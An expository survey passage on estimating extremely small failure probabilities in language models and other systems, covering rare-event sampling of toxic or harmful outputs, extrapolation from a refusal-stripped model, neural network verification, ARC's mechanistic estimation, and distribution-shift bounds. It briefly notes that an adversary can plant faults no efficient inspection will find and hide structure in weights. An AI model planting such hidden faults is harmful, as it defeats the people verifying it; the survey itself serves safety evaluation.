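*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to text. The method writes thousands of answers at once and stops at regular intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It then makes the groups roughly equal in size by copying answers in small, promising groups and dropping some from large, ordinary ones. The copies share their group's original weight. The estimate is unbiased however the method forms the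 groups, but bad groups make it useless in practice. With random groups, 91% of runs returned an estimate of zero.

In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text with a probability of 1.24 × 10^-5, estimated from about a million plain samples. Over 40 runs, the average estimates from the two best versions of the method were within about 4% of that figure. But the plain samples included only 13 toxic stories, so the reference figure has a standard error of about 28%, and the agreement can't show that the method is accurate to within 4%. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the probability itself. Liu and colleagues calculated that the method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling in this test.

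They also ran an experiment that resembles the second failure region. After collecting samples, they lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. Two samplers trained to produce the original kind of toxic story then gave estimates about 60% too low, because they rarely produced the newly included kind. The best versions of the splitting method stayed within about 2% of the true value, since every continuation came from the original model. Splitting keeps some ordinary samples, so it has a chance of finding kinds of failure that the tester didn't aim for. With a few thousand samples, that chance is good for a failure with a probability of 10^-4 but negligible for one of 10^-24.

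On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the best version estimated harmful-answer probabilities of between 0.25% and 3.8%, with errors between 14% and 26%. Four members of the team had described another method in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, published in August 2026. Liu and colleagues grouped that method with those that learn a biased sampler.

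### Extending a fitted curve

If testers can't produce failures even with a biased sampler, they can still measure less extreme events and extrapolate. Suppose someone has a million draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest of which will be a little under 5, and wants to know the chance of exceeding 21.27. If they know that the distribution is normal, they can estimate its mean and standard deviation from the data and calculate a probability that will usually be within about 40% of 10^-100. Again, a feasible number of samples has been enough to estimate a tiny probability, but this time nearly all of the information comes from knowing that the distribution is normal.

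A million draws can't confirm that a distribution is normal. Student's t distribution with 1,500 degrees of freedom is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the two are scaled to the same standard deviation, you couldn't reliably tell them apart from a million draws. Yet the t distribution's chance of exceeding 21.27 is about 2 × 10^-88, roughly two trillion times the normal distribution's 10^-100.

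A hidden component can cause a far larger error. Suppose one draw in a billion comes from a second bell curve, centered at 30. A million draws have a 0.1% chance of including any from this second curve. In the other 99.9% of cases, the data show no sign of it, and the extrapolation gives about 10^-100. The true probability is about 10^-9, because nearly every draw from the second curve exceeds 21.27. A rare hardware fault or an unusual kind of user could easily be such a component.

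*Extreme value theory* lets an analyst extrapolate without assuming a particular distribution. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approach one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions, as the threshold rises. The analyst can fit a curve from this family to the largest observations and extend it.

The theory assumes that the observations are i.i.d., or nearly so, and that the tail is regular enough for the limit to exist. The more troublesome assumption is that the threshold is high enough for the limit to be a good approximation, because the theorem doesn't specify how high that is. With the hidden component at 30, fitting the tail above a threshold of 3 or 4 reveals nothing about the part that matters.

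The approximation can be poor even without a hidden component. For a standard normal distribution, the limiting curve is an exponential decline. About 1,350 of a million draws exceed 3, by an average of 0.28. An exponential curve with that average puts the chance of exceeding 21.27 at about 10^-31, which is 69 orders of magnitude too high. Overestimating the failure probability is safer than underestimating it, but the analyst could not tell from the data which had happened.

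### Extrapolation in language models

Wu and Hilton tried extrapolation as well as sampling. Their main extrapolation method takes the numbers the model computes just before choosing a token and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run, as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. In principle, splitting the numbers into 21 independent parts would give more than 10^100 combinations.

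The method did worse than importance sampling, and its estimates for the largest model were typically off by a factor of about 9. More runs improved the estimates only up to a point. Wu and Hilton took this as a sign that the independence assumption was causing the error, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate rare events. Recombining parts also doesn't help if the event depends on only one of them.

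Wu and Hilton were still interested in methods like this because importance sampling has to find actual failures. They gave the example of a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash. But if the hash behaves like a random number, each value has a probability of 2^-256, or about 10^-77. This estimate comes from knowing how the function works, and mechanistic estimates apply the same idea to neural networks.

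Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolated from an unsafe model to a safe one. At each token, they mixed the scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of an unsafe version that lacked its tendency to refuse harmful requests, in proportions from entirely unsafe to entirely original. As the original model's share rose, the logarithm of the rate at which the mixture complied with a harmful request fell roughly linearly. They measured this rate where it was below 50% but still high enough to observe, then extended the line to estimate the original model's rate.

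To test the method, they chose prompts on which the original model had never complied in 100 runs, and then ran each prompt 100,000 times. They measured how well the predictions separated prompts with at least one harmful answer from prompts with none. Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. This tests only ranking, though, and a method could rank prompts well while getting every probability wrong by a factor of ten.

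Pernice and Aranguri acknowledged that the straight line is only an observed pattern and might not appear in other settings. If the line is steep enough, extrapolating it can give a probability of 10^-100 as easily as 10^-6. If the original model also fails in some way unrelated to its refusals, that failure, like the hidden component at 30, may not show up in the mixtures where compliance is common.

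In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolated across prompts instead. A developer might test a few thousand prompts before release, while users will send billions. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful response to each test prompt, studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and extended the trend to the number expected in deployment. Dorman and colleagues, whose method works on one prompt at a time, suggested combining the two methods.

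Pernice and Aranguri pointed out that the trend Jones and colleagues observed may depend more on how harmful the prompts in the collection are than on the randomness of the model's answers. If so, the forecast holds only for more prompts of the same kind. Also, going from a thousand prompts to a billion extends the trend by six orders of magnitude, whereas a claim about one prompt in 10^100 would extend it by 97.

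### The limits of checking

Most of these studies checked their estimates against plain sampling, so the number of plain samples they could draw limited how small a probability they could check.

| Work | Plain samples used as a check | Smallest probability this can check |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 4.3 billion for each model and kind of input | About 10^-9 |
| Dorman and colleagues | 4.2 million | About 10^-6 |
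| Liu and colleagues | 1 million for each story prompt | About 10^-5 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | 100,000 for each prompt | About 10^-5 |

Even at these limits the checks are rough. An event with probability 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference probability has a standard error of about 50%.

Even if a method passed every check down to 10^-9, using it for rarer events would mean assuming that it still works there. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about formulas for joint failures. A second failure region with a probability of 10^-20 would make no visible difference in a test at 10^-6, but an estimate of 10^-100 that missed it would be too low by a factor of 10^80.

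## Calculating the probability from the system's internals

A run of passed tests can't distinguish a perfect system from one that fails once in 10^90 uses. But someone who can read the system's code or weights may be able to prove that it never fails, or to calculate roughly how often to expect a failure.

### Proving that no input causes a failure

A neural network is made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

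Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each ranging from 0 to 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum. The network fails if its output exceeds 1.5.

The quickest way to look for a proof is to track the range of each number. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron gives a value from 0 to 1, and the output is at most 2. This doesn't rule out a failure, because it allows both neurons to reach their maximum at once. Splitting the problem into two cases does rule it out. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is x₂ − x₁, also at most 1. This proves that the failure probability is exactly zero, whatever the distribution of the inputs, without running the network on any of them.

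*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the best verification tools, which work in a similar way but with much better range calculations. One long-standing test for these tools is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. If every neuron could be either on or off, there would be 2^300 (about 10^90) cases, so a tool has to settle most of them in bulk. In the original work on these networks, some properties took days to verify and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

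The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, on networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). The winning tool settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

Many of these problems concern a small set of inputs. For an image classifier, a typical property is that the label of one particular picture stays the same when each color value changes by up to 2/255. One such classifier labeled 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and the winning tool could prove this kind of stability for 66.0%. Those 6,604 proofs each cover only one picture and small changes to it. The chance that the property holds for a new picture is estimated from the test pictures, as in ordinary testing.

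If a theorem rules out failure on every input in a set S, the failure probability is at most the probability that an input falls outside S. For the two-neuron network, S contains every possible input. If users can send inputs outside S, someone has to bound the chance that they will. Observing a million inputs that all fall inside S shows only that this chance is below about 3 in a million.

A proof is also only as good as its specification. One of the ACAS Xu properties requires that, for certain distances and speeds, the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this doesn't show that the turn it recommends instead is a good one. The axioms matter too. Many verification tools reason about exact real numbers, for example, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. (Tools and hardware can also make mistakes, and even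 the winner gave one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect.)

### Why no method can handle every program

Verification gets harder as programs grow, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that no method will be fast for all programs. Suppose a circuit takes n bits and outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any input makes it fail is *NP-complete*. This means that a failing input is quick to check, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would lead to fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The complementary problem, deciding whether no input makes the circuit fail, is *coNP-complete*. Most computer scientists believe that neither problem has a fast general method.

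Calculating the failure probability exactly requires counting the failing inputs. This is *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Even a rough estimate can be hard, because a method that gets every failure probability right to within a factor of ten can tell zero from nonzero, which solves the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any input fails.

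For a circuit with 332 input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, a single failing input gives a failure probability of 2^-332, slightly more than 10^-100. Showing that the probability is below 10^-100 therefore means showing that no input fails. For this circuit, the two readings of the objector's 2013 claim, one about whether a failure exists and the other about how often the system fails, are equivalent.

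Neural networks present the same difficulty because they can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a, b and c are 1 when the statements A, B and C are true and 0 when they are false. The clause "A or B or not C" is false only when c is 1 and the other two are 0, so a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. If the network's output is 1 minus the sum of such neurons, one for each clause, it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. Proving that the output never reaches 1 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode puzzles with known answers in this way, to catch tools that give wrong verdicts.

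*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that even small networks can be hard to verify because verification is NP-complete. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete.

These results apply to methods that have to work on every program. Engineers can still build programs that are easy to verify, and some training methods aim to produce networks for which simple range calculations are enough. But the results are a serious obstacle if the builder is an adversary, who can, under standard cryptographic assumptions, plant faults that no efficient inspection of the system will find.

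### Estimating without a proof

A *mechanistic estimate* is a probability calculated from a system's structure, without running the system on sampled inputs or proving that the answer is right. One example is the earlier estimate that the SHA-256 hash function produces any given value with probability 2^-256.

Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives an example from number theory in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The task is to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate might instead start from the presumption that each number is equally likely to have an even or an odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. The 1,000 checks then provide no evidence about the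 other billion numbers, so the estimate rises only to 50.000002%. The true share is within 0.01 percentage points of 50%, so the mechanistic estimate is far better here.

If the presumptions had been badly wrong, the estimate would have been too, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the error. ARC responds that a surprising regularity in a computation always has a reason, and that an estimator can account for it once someone points it out. An explanation of a neural network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimating algorithm has to use it.

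### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned this idea into a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*, which compares a mechanistic estimator with plain sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Suppose M is a network that outputs a single number, and we want its average output over random inputs. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of a catastrophe. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² × Var(M), where Var(M) is the variance of the output.

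According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator G that does at least as well. G receives the network's parameters, a tolerance ε, and an explanation of the network's structure whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the parameters' length. G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most ε² × Var(M). G must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Winer says a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, even for a small component of the network.

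*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares the explanation to an X-ray of a four-digit combination lock. If the X-ray shows that the first digit must be 8, only 1,000 of the 10,000 combinations are left to try.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by giving the network a second input, called the context. The explanation must be fixed before the context is drawn at random, and G must then estimate the network's average output for that context. A table of answers for every context would be too long, so the explanation has to describe something more general about the network.

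An explanation may exist but be impossible to find. A stronger version of the conjecture therefore requires an algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training. If that worked, training would take roughly twice as much computation.

The principle requires G only to match sampling, because some behavior has no structure left to explain. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit's output depends only on its first 10 input bits, and its outputs for the 1,024 possible patterns are effectively random. An explanation can include the fact that the other bits don't matter, but G still has to look up the outputs one by one. If it has time for only 512, its error will be only somewhat smaller than a sampler's. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even in such cases would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of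 structure.

For very rare failures, matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough. If the true probability is p, an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p². The variance is about p, so this estimator meets the error condition whenever p is below about ε². For a failure probability of 10^-100, the condition excludes an answer of zero only once the budget reaches about 10^100 runs. A useful estimate would have to rely on the extra accuracy that ARC hopes to gain from structure.

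### Wide random networks

The most complete result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They have random weights and wide layers (many neurons in each), and their inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

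The method calculates the distribution of values in each layer from the distribution in the layer before. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of independent normal numbers. This sum is also normal, and its mean and variance follow from the weights. Applying ReLU gives a value that is no longer normal, but its mean and variance are easy to calculate. For a sum with mean 0 and variance 1, they are about 0.40 and 0.34. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such values with random weights, so its sum is again close to normal, and the same calculation can be repeated for each layer up to the output.

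Neurons in the same layer share their inputs, so they are correlated. A more accurate version of the method also tracks the covariance of every pair of neurons. To a first approximation, ReLU multiplies the covariance of two neurons by each neuron's probability of having a positive sum. If each sum is positive half the time, the covariance falls to a quarter.

Means, variances and covariances belong to a series of statistics called *cumulants*. Means are first-order cumulants, and variances and covariances are second-order. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from normal. Third-order cumulants, for example, include a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. The method keeps the cumulants up to some order K and discards most of the rest.

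Wu and colleagues proved that, at a fixed depth, their method takes fewer steps than sampling when the network is wide enough. For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε². The best version of their method takes about n/ε² steps when ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, and the error is an average over random weights, so individual networks can be exceptions.

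The method also needed a more careful approximation for each neuron's variance than for its covariance with other neurons. The approximation that works for pairs of different neurons leaves an error in the variances that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Without this correction and a related one, the method performed worse than sampling.

In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they became less efficient than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

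For rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's sum exceeds 3 in the last hidden layer of a four-layer network. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Sampling that many runs can't usefully estimate probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million, which is 100 times lower. It did better than every alternative they tried down to about 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. For rarer events still, no method did much better than guessing zero.

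One reason is that, as with Student's t distribution, small departures from the normal distribution matter more further out in the tail. In a gamma distribution, a skewness of 0.01 raises a tail probability of 10^-6 by about 20%, but one of 10^-100 by a factor of about 3 million. An estimator for probabilities near 10^-100 would therefore need very accurate third-order cumulants, and probably many higher-order ones as well.

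The theorem doesn't help with probabilities this small either. A typical error of 10^-100 means a mean squared error of 10^-200. The method's squared error scales as 1/n^K, so for a network 256 neurons wide it would need cumulants up to about order 84. Ignoring constant factors, that would take about 10^202 operations, more than it would take to sample 10^100 inputs.

ARC has since launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve these algorithms.

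### Products of random conditions

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to events that require many conditions to hold at once. One problem is to estimate the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of each of k random directions. This is also the probability that k neurons in the first layer of a random network are all active.

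If the directions were at right angles, the conditions would be independent, and the probability would be exactly 2^-k. With 333 directions, that is below 10^-100, and the calculation takes no samples. This is a geometric version of the three-condition example, but here independence follows from a theorem about normal distributions. Random directions are only nearly at right angles, so the conditions are slightly dependent, and the estimator has to account for this.

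The estimator adds one condition at a time. Writing out the exact combination of all the conditions would soon become unmanageable, so after each step the estimator replaces the result with a simpler function, chosen to keep the information that will probably matter most for the final answer. ARC calls this alternation of exact and simplifying steps *deduction-projection*. The method for wide networks has the same form.

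ARC used related methods to estimate how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. Counting the solutions exactly is #P-complete in general, but here the puzzles are random and the estimates only have to be good on average. For both problems, the methods roughly matched or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They did worse on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. (A permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs.)

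These results, like the principle, concern how an estimate's average squared error compares with that of sampling. They don't show that an estimate near 10^-100 would be right to within even a factor of a million.

### Trained networks and real inputs

The method for wide networks depends on random weights, and training can create the high-order dependencies that the method discards. For example, a network might learn to respond only when twenty features occur together, and statistics about pairs or triples of neurons might not reveal this. ARC suspects that the estimator would need extra information about which of these dependencies to track, updated at each step of training.

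Even small networks show signs of the problem. Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggested that the estimates might have become less reliable once the network was no longer random. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the weights after that layer are trained.

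Winer admits that ARC lacks a good general way to describe structure and doesn't fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind. An adversary could hide structure in finished weights, so ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. That would not help someone who receives a finished network without its training record.

Another gap is that the results for random networks assume normally distributed inputs, whereas a real chatbot's inputs come from its users. Winer points out that nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help instead of relationship advice, so it has to be measured. He considers it safe to learn about the inputs by sampling, because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimized to look good when tested. But this brings back the limits of sampling. If some kind of request arrives once in 10^30 uses, no data set will contain it, and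 even an estimator based on a perfect analysis of the network will assign that request the wrong probability unless the assumed form of the input distribution happens to be right. ARC has spent little time on this part of the problem.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, described its program in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He wrote that nobody can yet predict from a large language model's internals how often it will solve simple math problems, so researchers have to run the model and count its correct answers.

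### Whether structure favors proofs

The objector in 2013 argued that if self-modification has enough structure for strong theorems, a statistical method should be able to exploit some of that structure. Wu and colleagues make a similar but bolder conjecture, that a mechanistic method can match any way of estimating a network's behavior if it is given a record of how the network was trained. If so, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

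The random networks support part of the objector's case. Nobody needed a proof about each network to estimate the probabilities of events that sampling would have missed. The estimates are accurate for the same reason the theorem works, which is that sums of many small random terms are nearly normal. Estimates are also possible where there is no proof yet. For example, nobody has proved that SHA-256 produces each value about equally often, but 2^-256 is still a sensible estimate of the probability of any particular value.

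But these methods succeed by replacing tests with deduction, so they do little to support the original claim about statistical tests. They can also miss errors that a proof would expose. In the two-neuron network, the proof had to account for every input, so a checker could find an overlooked case. An estimator can leave out a dependence between two neurons and still return a number. At a probability of 10^-6, researchers can catch such an error by sampling, as Wu and colleagues did with about 17 billion runs per network. At 10^-100 they can't, so they would need some other reason to believe that the explanation leaves out no failure with a probability of, say, 10^-90.

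## When deployment differs from the tests

A run of tests with no failures bounds the failure probability for inputs drawn from the test distribution. The respondent in 2013 thought the bound carries over to real use only if the deployment distribution is the same "down to the 100th decimal place". Whether the match has to be that close depends on how the two distributions differ.

### Three kinds of difference

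Suppose someone has somehow shown that a system fails with probability p = 10^-100 on the test distribution. Suppose also that a share η of deployment inputs is of a kind that never occurs in testing, while the rest follow the test distribution exactly. The familiar inputs fail with probability p, and the new ones might all fail, so the overall failure probability can be as high as

(1 − η)p + η.

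With η = 10^-12, this is 10^-12, and making p smaller doesn't help. A service that handles a billion requests a day would receive one of these new inputs about once every three years. Even if the system fails on only one in a million of them, its failure probability is 10^-18, and none of the tests provides evidence that it does that well.

Statisticians measure this kind of difference by the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The failing inputs are one such set, so the failure probability can rise by at most this distance. A tester who knows only the distance has to allow for the full rise, so keeping the failure probability near 10^-100 requires a distance of about 10^-100, which is the respondent's hundredth decimal place.

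The requirement is much weaker if deployment only changes how common the tested inputs are. The *likelihood ratio* of an input is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in testing. Multiplying each failing input's test probability by its likelihood ratio and adding the results gives the failure probability in deployment. If no ratio exceeds C, this is at most C × p, where p is the failure probability in testing. So if the tester underestimated how common some inputs are by up to a factor of ten, a failure probability of 10^-100 in testing becomes at most 10^-99 in deployment.

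The two distributions can still be very different. Suppose deployment uses only a tenth of the tested inputs, each ten times as often as in testing. The total variation distance is then 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, but the failure probability is at most 10^-99.

Long inputs are a problem, though, because the ratios for individual words multiply. If each word of a 1,000-word text is up to 10% more likely in deployment than in testing, given the words before it, the whole text can be up to 1.1^1000 (about 10^41) times as likely. At 26% per word, the factor can exceed 10^100, so a failure probability of 10^-100 in testing would no longer rule out frequent failures in deployment.

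A tester may also know only the ratio's average size. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of deployment from testing is the average of the ratio's natural logarithm over deployment inputs, measured in nats. Two bell curves with standard deviation 1 have a divergence of 1 nat if their means are 1.41 apart. About a dozen samples from each would usually reveal that difference.

Let q be the failure probability in deployment. Sorting the inputs into only two groups, those that fail and those that don't, can't increase the divergence. So if the divergence is 1 nat,

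q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 1.

For p = 10^-100, the largest q that satisfies this is about 0.45%. (A simpler but cruder bound, (1 + ln 2)/ln(1/p), gives 0.7%.) The failure probability can reach 0.45% if deployment makes every failing input about 4.5 × 10^97 times as common and keeps the other inputs in the same proportions to one another. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 225, and it applies to 0.45% of deployment inputs, so it adds only about 1 to the average.

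Going from 10^-100 to 10^-400, as the objector suggested, makes a large difference in only one of these cases.

| What the tester knows about deployment | Highest possible failure probability if it was 10^-100 in testing | Highest possible failure probability if it was 10^-400 in testing |
|---|---|---|
| A share 10^-12 of inputs is of a new kind | 10^-12 | 10^-12 |
| No input is more than 10 times as likely as in testing | 10^-99 | 10^-399 |
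| The divergence from testing is 1 nat | 0.45% | 0.11% |

The respondent was therefore right about inputs that testing never covers, but too strict about inputs that are merely more common in use.

Knowing the form of the change can also help a great deal. The earlier system receives a number from a standard normal distribution and fails above 21.27. If the mean moves by 1.41, the divergence is 1 nat, but the failure probability rises only to about 5 × 10^-88. This loses twelve decimal places, whereas almost all of them could be lost if we knew only the divergence.

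### Operational testing

*Operational testing* means choosing test inputs with the probabilities they have in real use. These probabilities matter because software doesn't wear out. A fault causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise, so its contribution to the failure probability is the probability of those circumstances. The test probabilities don't have to match exactly if the likelihood ratio (an input's probability in use divided by its probability in testing) has a known upper bound, though Rushby called random testing statistically valid only with an exact match.

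Engineers also run tests for other purposes, and the results are hard to turn into a failure probability. The guidelines for airborne software that Rushby discussed set 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure would be catastrophic. The second group needs a stricter form of coverage testing, which checks how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Rushby questioned how stricter testing could lower the failure probability from around 10^-7 to 10^-9, since such tests don't reflect how often each input occurs in real use.

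A tester who knows the kinds of use but not how common each will be can still limit the likelihood ratio by testing each kind equally. With ten kinds, each gets a tenth of the tests, so none can be more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing. The unknown mix therefore weakens the bound on the failure probability by at most a factor of ten, or one decimal place. With a thousand kinds, it could weaken the bound by up to three decimal places.

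This works only if the list is complete and the tester has the right distribution within each kind. Rushby thought the main source of failure in safety-critical systems was misunderstood requirements or assumptions. A team that misunderstands where its system will operate is likely to leave the same situations out of its tests.

### Why samples cannot confirm the match

The tester could collect real inputs and compare them with the tests. If n real inputs are all of kinds the tests covered, the rule of three shows only that other kinds make up less than about 3/n of real inputs. Lowering that bound to 10^-100 takes 3 × 10^100 inputs, as many as testing the system directly would take.

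This calculation assumes that the tester would recognize a new kind of input on sight. Otherwise, even large differences between the tests and deployment can go unnoticed. Suppose the tests draw all 10^101 possible 42-byte inputs equally often, while deployment uses only a randomly chosen one in a million of them. The likelihood ratio of those inputs is a million, which would weaken the bound by a factor of a million. But a list of deployment inputs looks just as random as a list of tests until inputs start to repeat, which takes more than 10^47 of them.

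So a bound on the likelihood ratio has to be based on knowledge of where the inputs come from. In the mathematical cases, the tester has this knowledge because the tester makes the random choices.

An operator can check a random sample of real runs after they finish. The sample then represents all the runs from that period. But any catastrophe in those runs has already happened, and users may behave differently in the next period.

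### Estimating errors from agreement

Researchers have looked for guarantees that hold when deployment data is distributed differently from test data. In 2016, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang showed how to estimate a model's error rate on a new distribution without knowing the correct answers for it. Their method assumes that the model's input features fall into three groups that are independent of each other once the correct answer is known.

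A simplified version with three classifiers shows how this is possible. Each classifier answers yes or no, and their errors are independent whatever the correct answer is. If their error rates are e₁, e₂ and e₃, the rate at which the first two agree minus the rate at which they disagree is (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Call this c₁₂, and define c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. Then

(1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

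Suppose the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of inputs. The differences between their agreement and disagreement rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and the first classifier is wrong either 10% or 90% of the time. Both are possible because three classifiers that are usually wrong agree as often as three that are usually right. The tester needs some other reason to rule out 90%.

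The formula works for any deployment distribution on which the classifiers' errors are independent, but agreement rates can't reveal a mistake that all three share. If all three make the same mistake on another 1% of inputs, the true error rate rises to 10.9%, while the formula still gives 10.0%. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that such shared mistakes are common among language models. Even if the errors are independent, the tester has to measure the agreement rates by sampling, and a million inputs give the error rate only to within roughly 0.1 percentage points.

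### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to let the system decline to answer. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues formalized this in 2020 as *PQ learning*, named after the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The learner receives labeled examples from P and unlabeled ones from Q. It produces a classifier and a selector, which decides whether to answer. The selector may reject at most a share ε of inputs from P. On inputs from Q, the chance that the system answers and is wrong must also be at most ε, however different the two distributions are.

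The learner first trains a classifier on the labeled examples. It then looks for a rival rule that gives the same answers on the training data but different answers on many deployment inputs. The training data doesn't show which rule is right on those inputs, so the selector rejects them. The learner repeats this until it finds no more rivals. The correct rule also fits the training data, so if the classifier were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the correct rule would be a rival and the search would have found it.

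This argument assumes that the correct rule is among those the learner searches and stays the same in deployment. Suppose the training inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "no" for those up to 0.4 and "yes" for those from 0.5. If the learner searches only rules with a single threshold, it answers "yes" to an input of 5, because every rule that fits the training data does. If it also searches rules that switch back to "no" at some higher number, it has to decline to answer, because the rules that fit disagree about 5.

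Finding rivals can take too much computation. In 2024, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which the learner can reject the whole set of deployment inputs instead of individual ones. If it accepts, its error on them must be at most ε. It must accept if the training and deployment distributions are the same, so it can't simply reject everything. They found efficient methods for halfspaces, which are rules that answer according to whether a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. Their guarantees hold for any deployment distribution, but only if the training distribution has a convenient form, such as a bell curve.

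Some such assumption is necessary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without it, rejecting whole sets is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. In the proof, a learner that rejects a set has found some difference between the distributions. By looking for such differences repeatedly, it can divide the inputs into regions and abstain on those that contain almost only deployment inputs. An efficient method for halfspaces on arbitrary training data would therefore also solve a problem in learning theory that has been open for decades.

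The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their correct answers before deployment. For a halfspace with a threshold of zero, it asks about random points from a bell curve. The average of the points labeled "yes" lies roughly in the direction of the true weights. If the weights and all inputs are scaled to length 1, then with ten features and 200,000 questions, the chance that the estimated weights are more than 0.1 away from the true ones is below 10^-100. The learner can then answer whenever its estimated total is at least 0.2 from zero. As long as the estimated weights are within 0.1 of the true ones, the true total is within 0.1 of the estimate, so it has the same sign and the answer is right.

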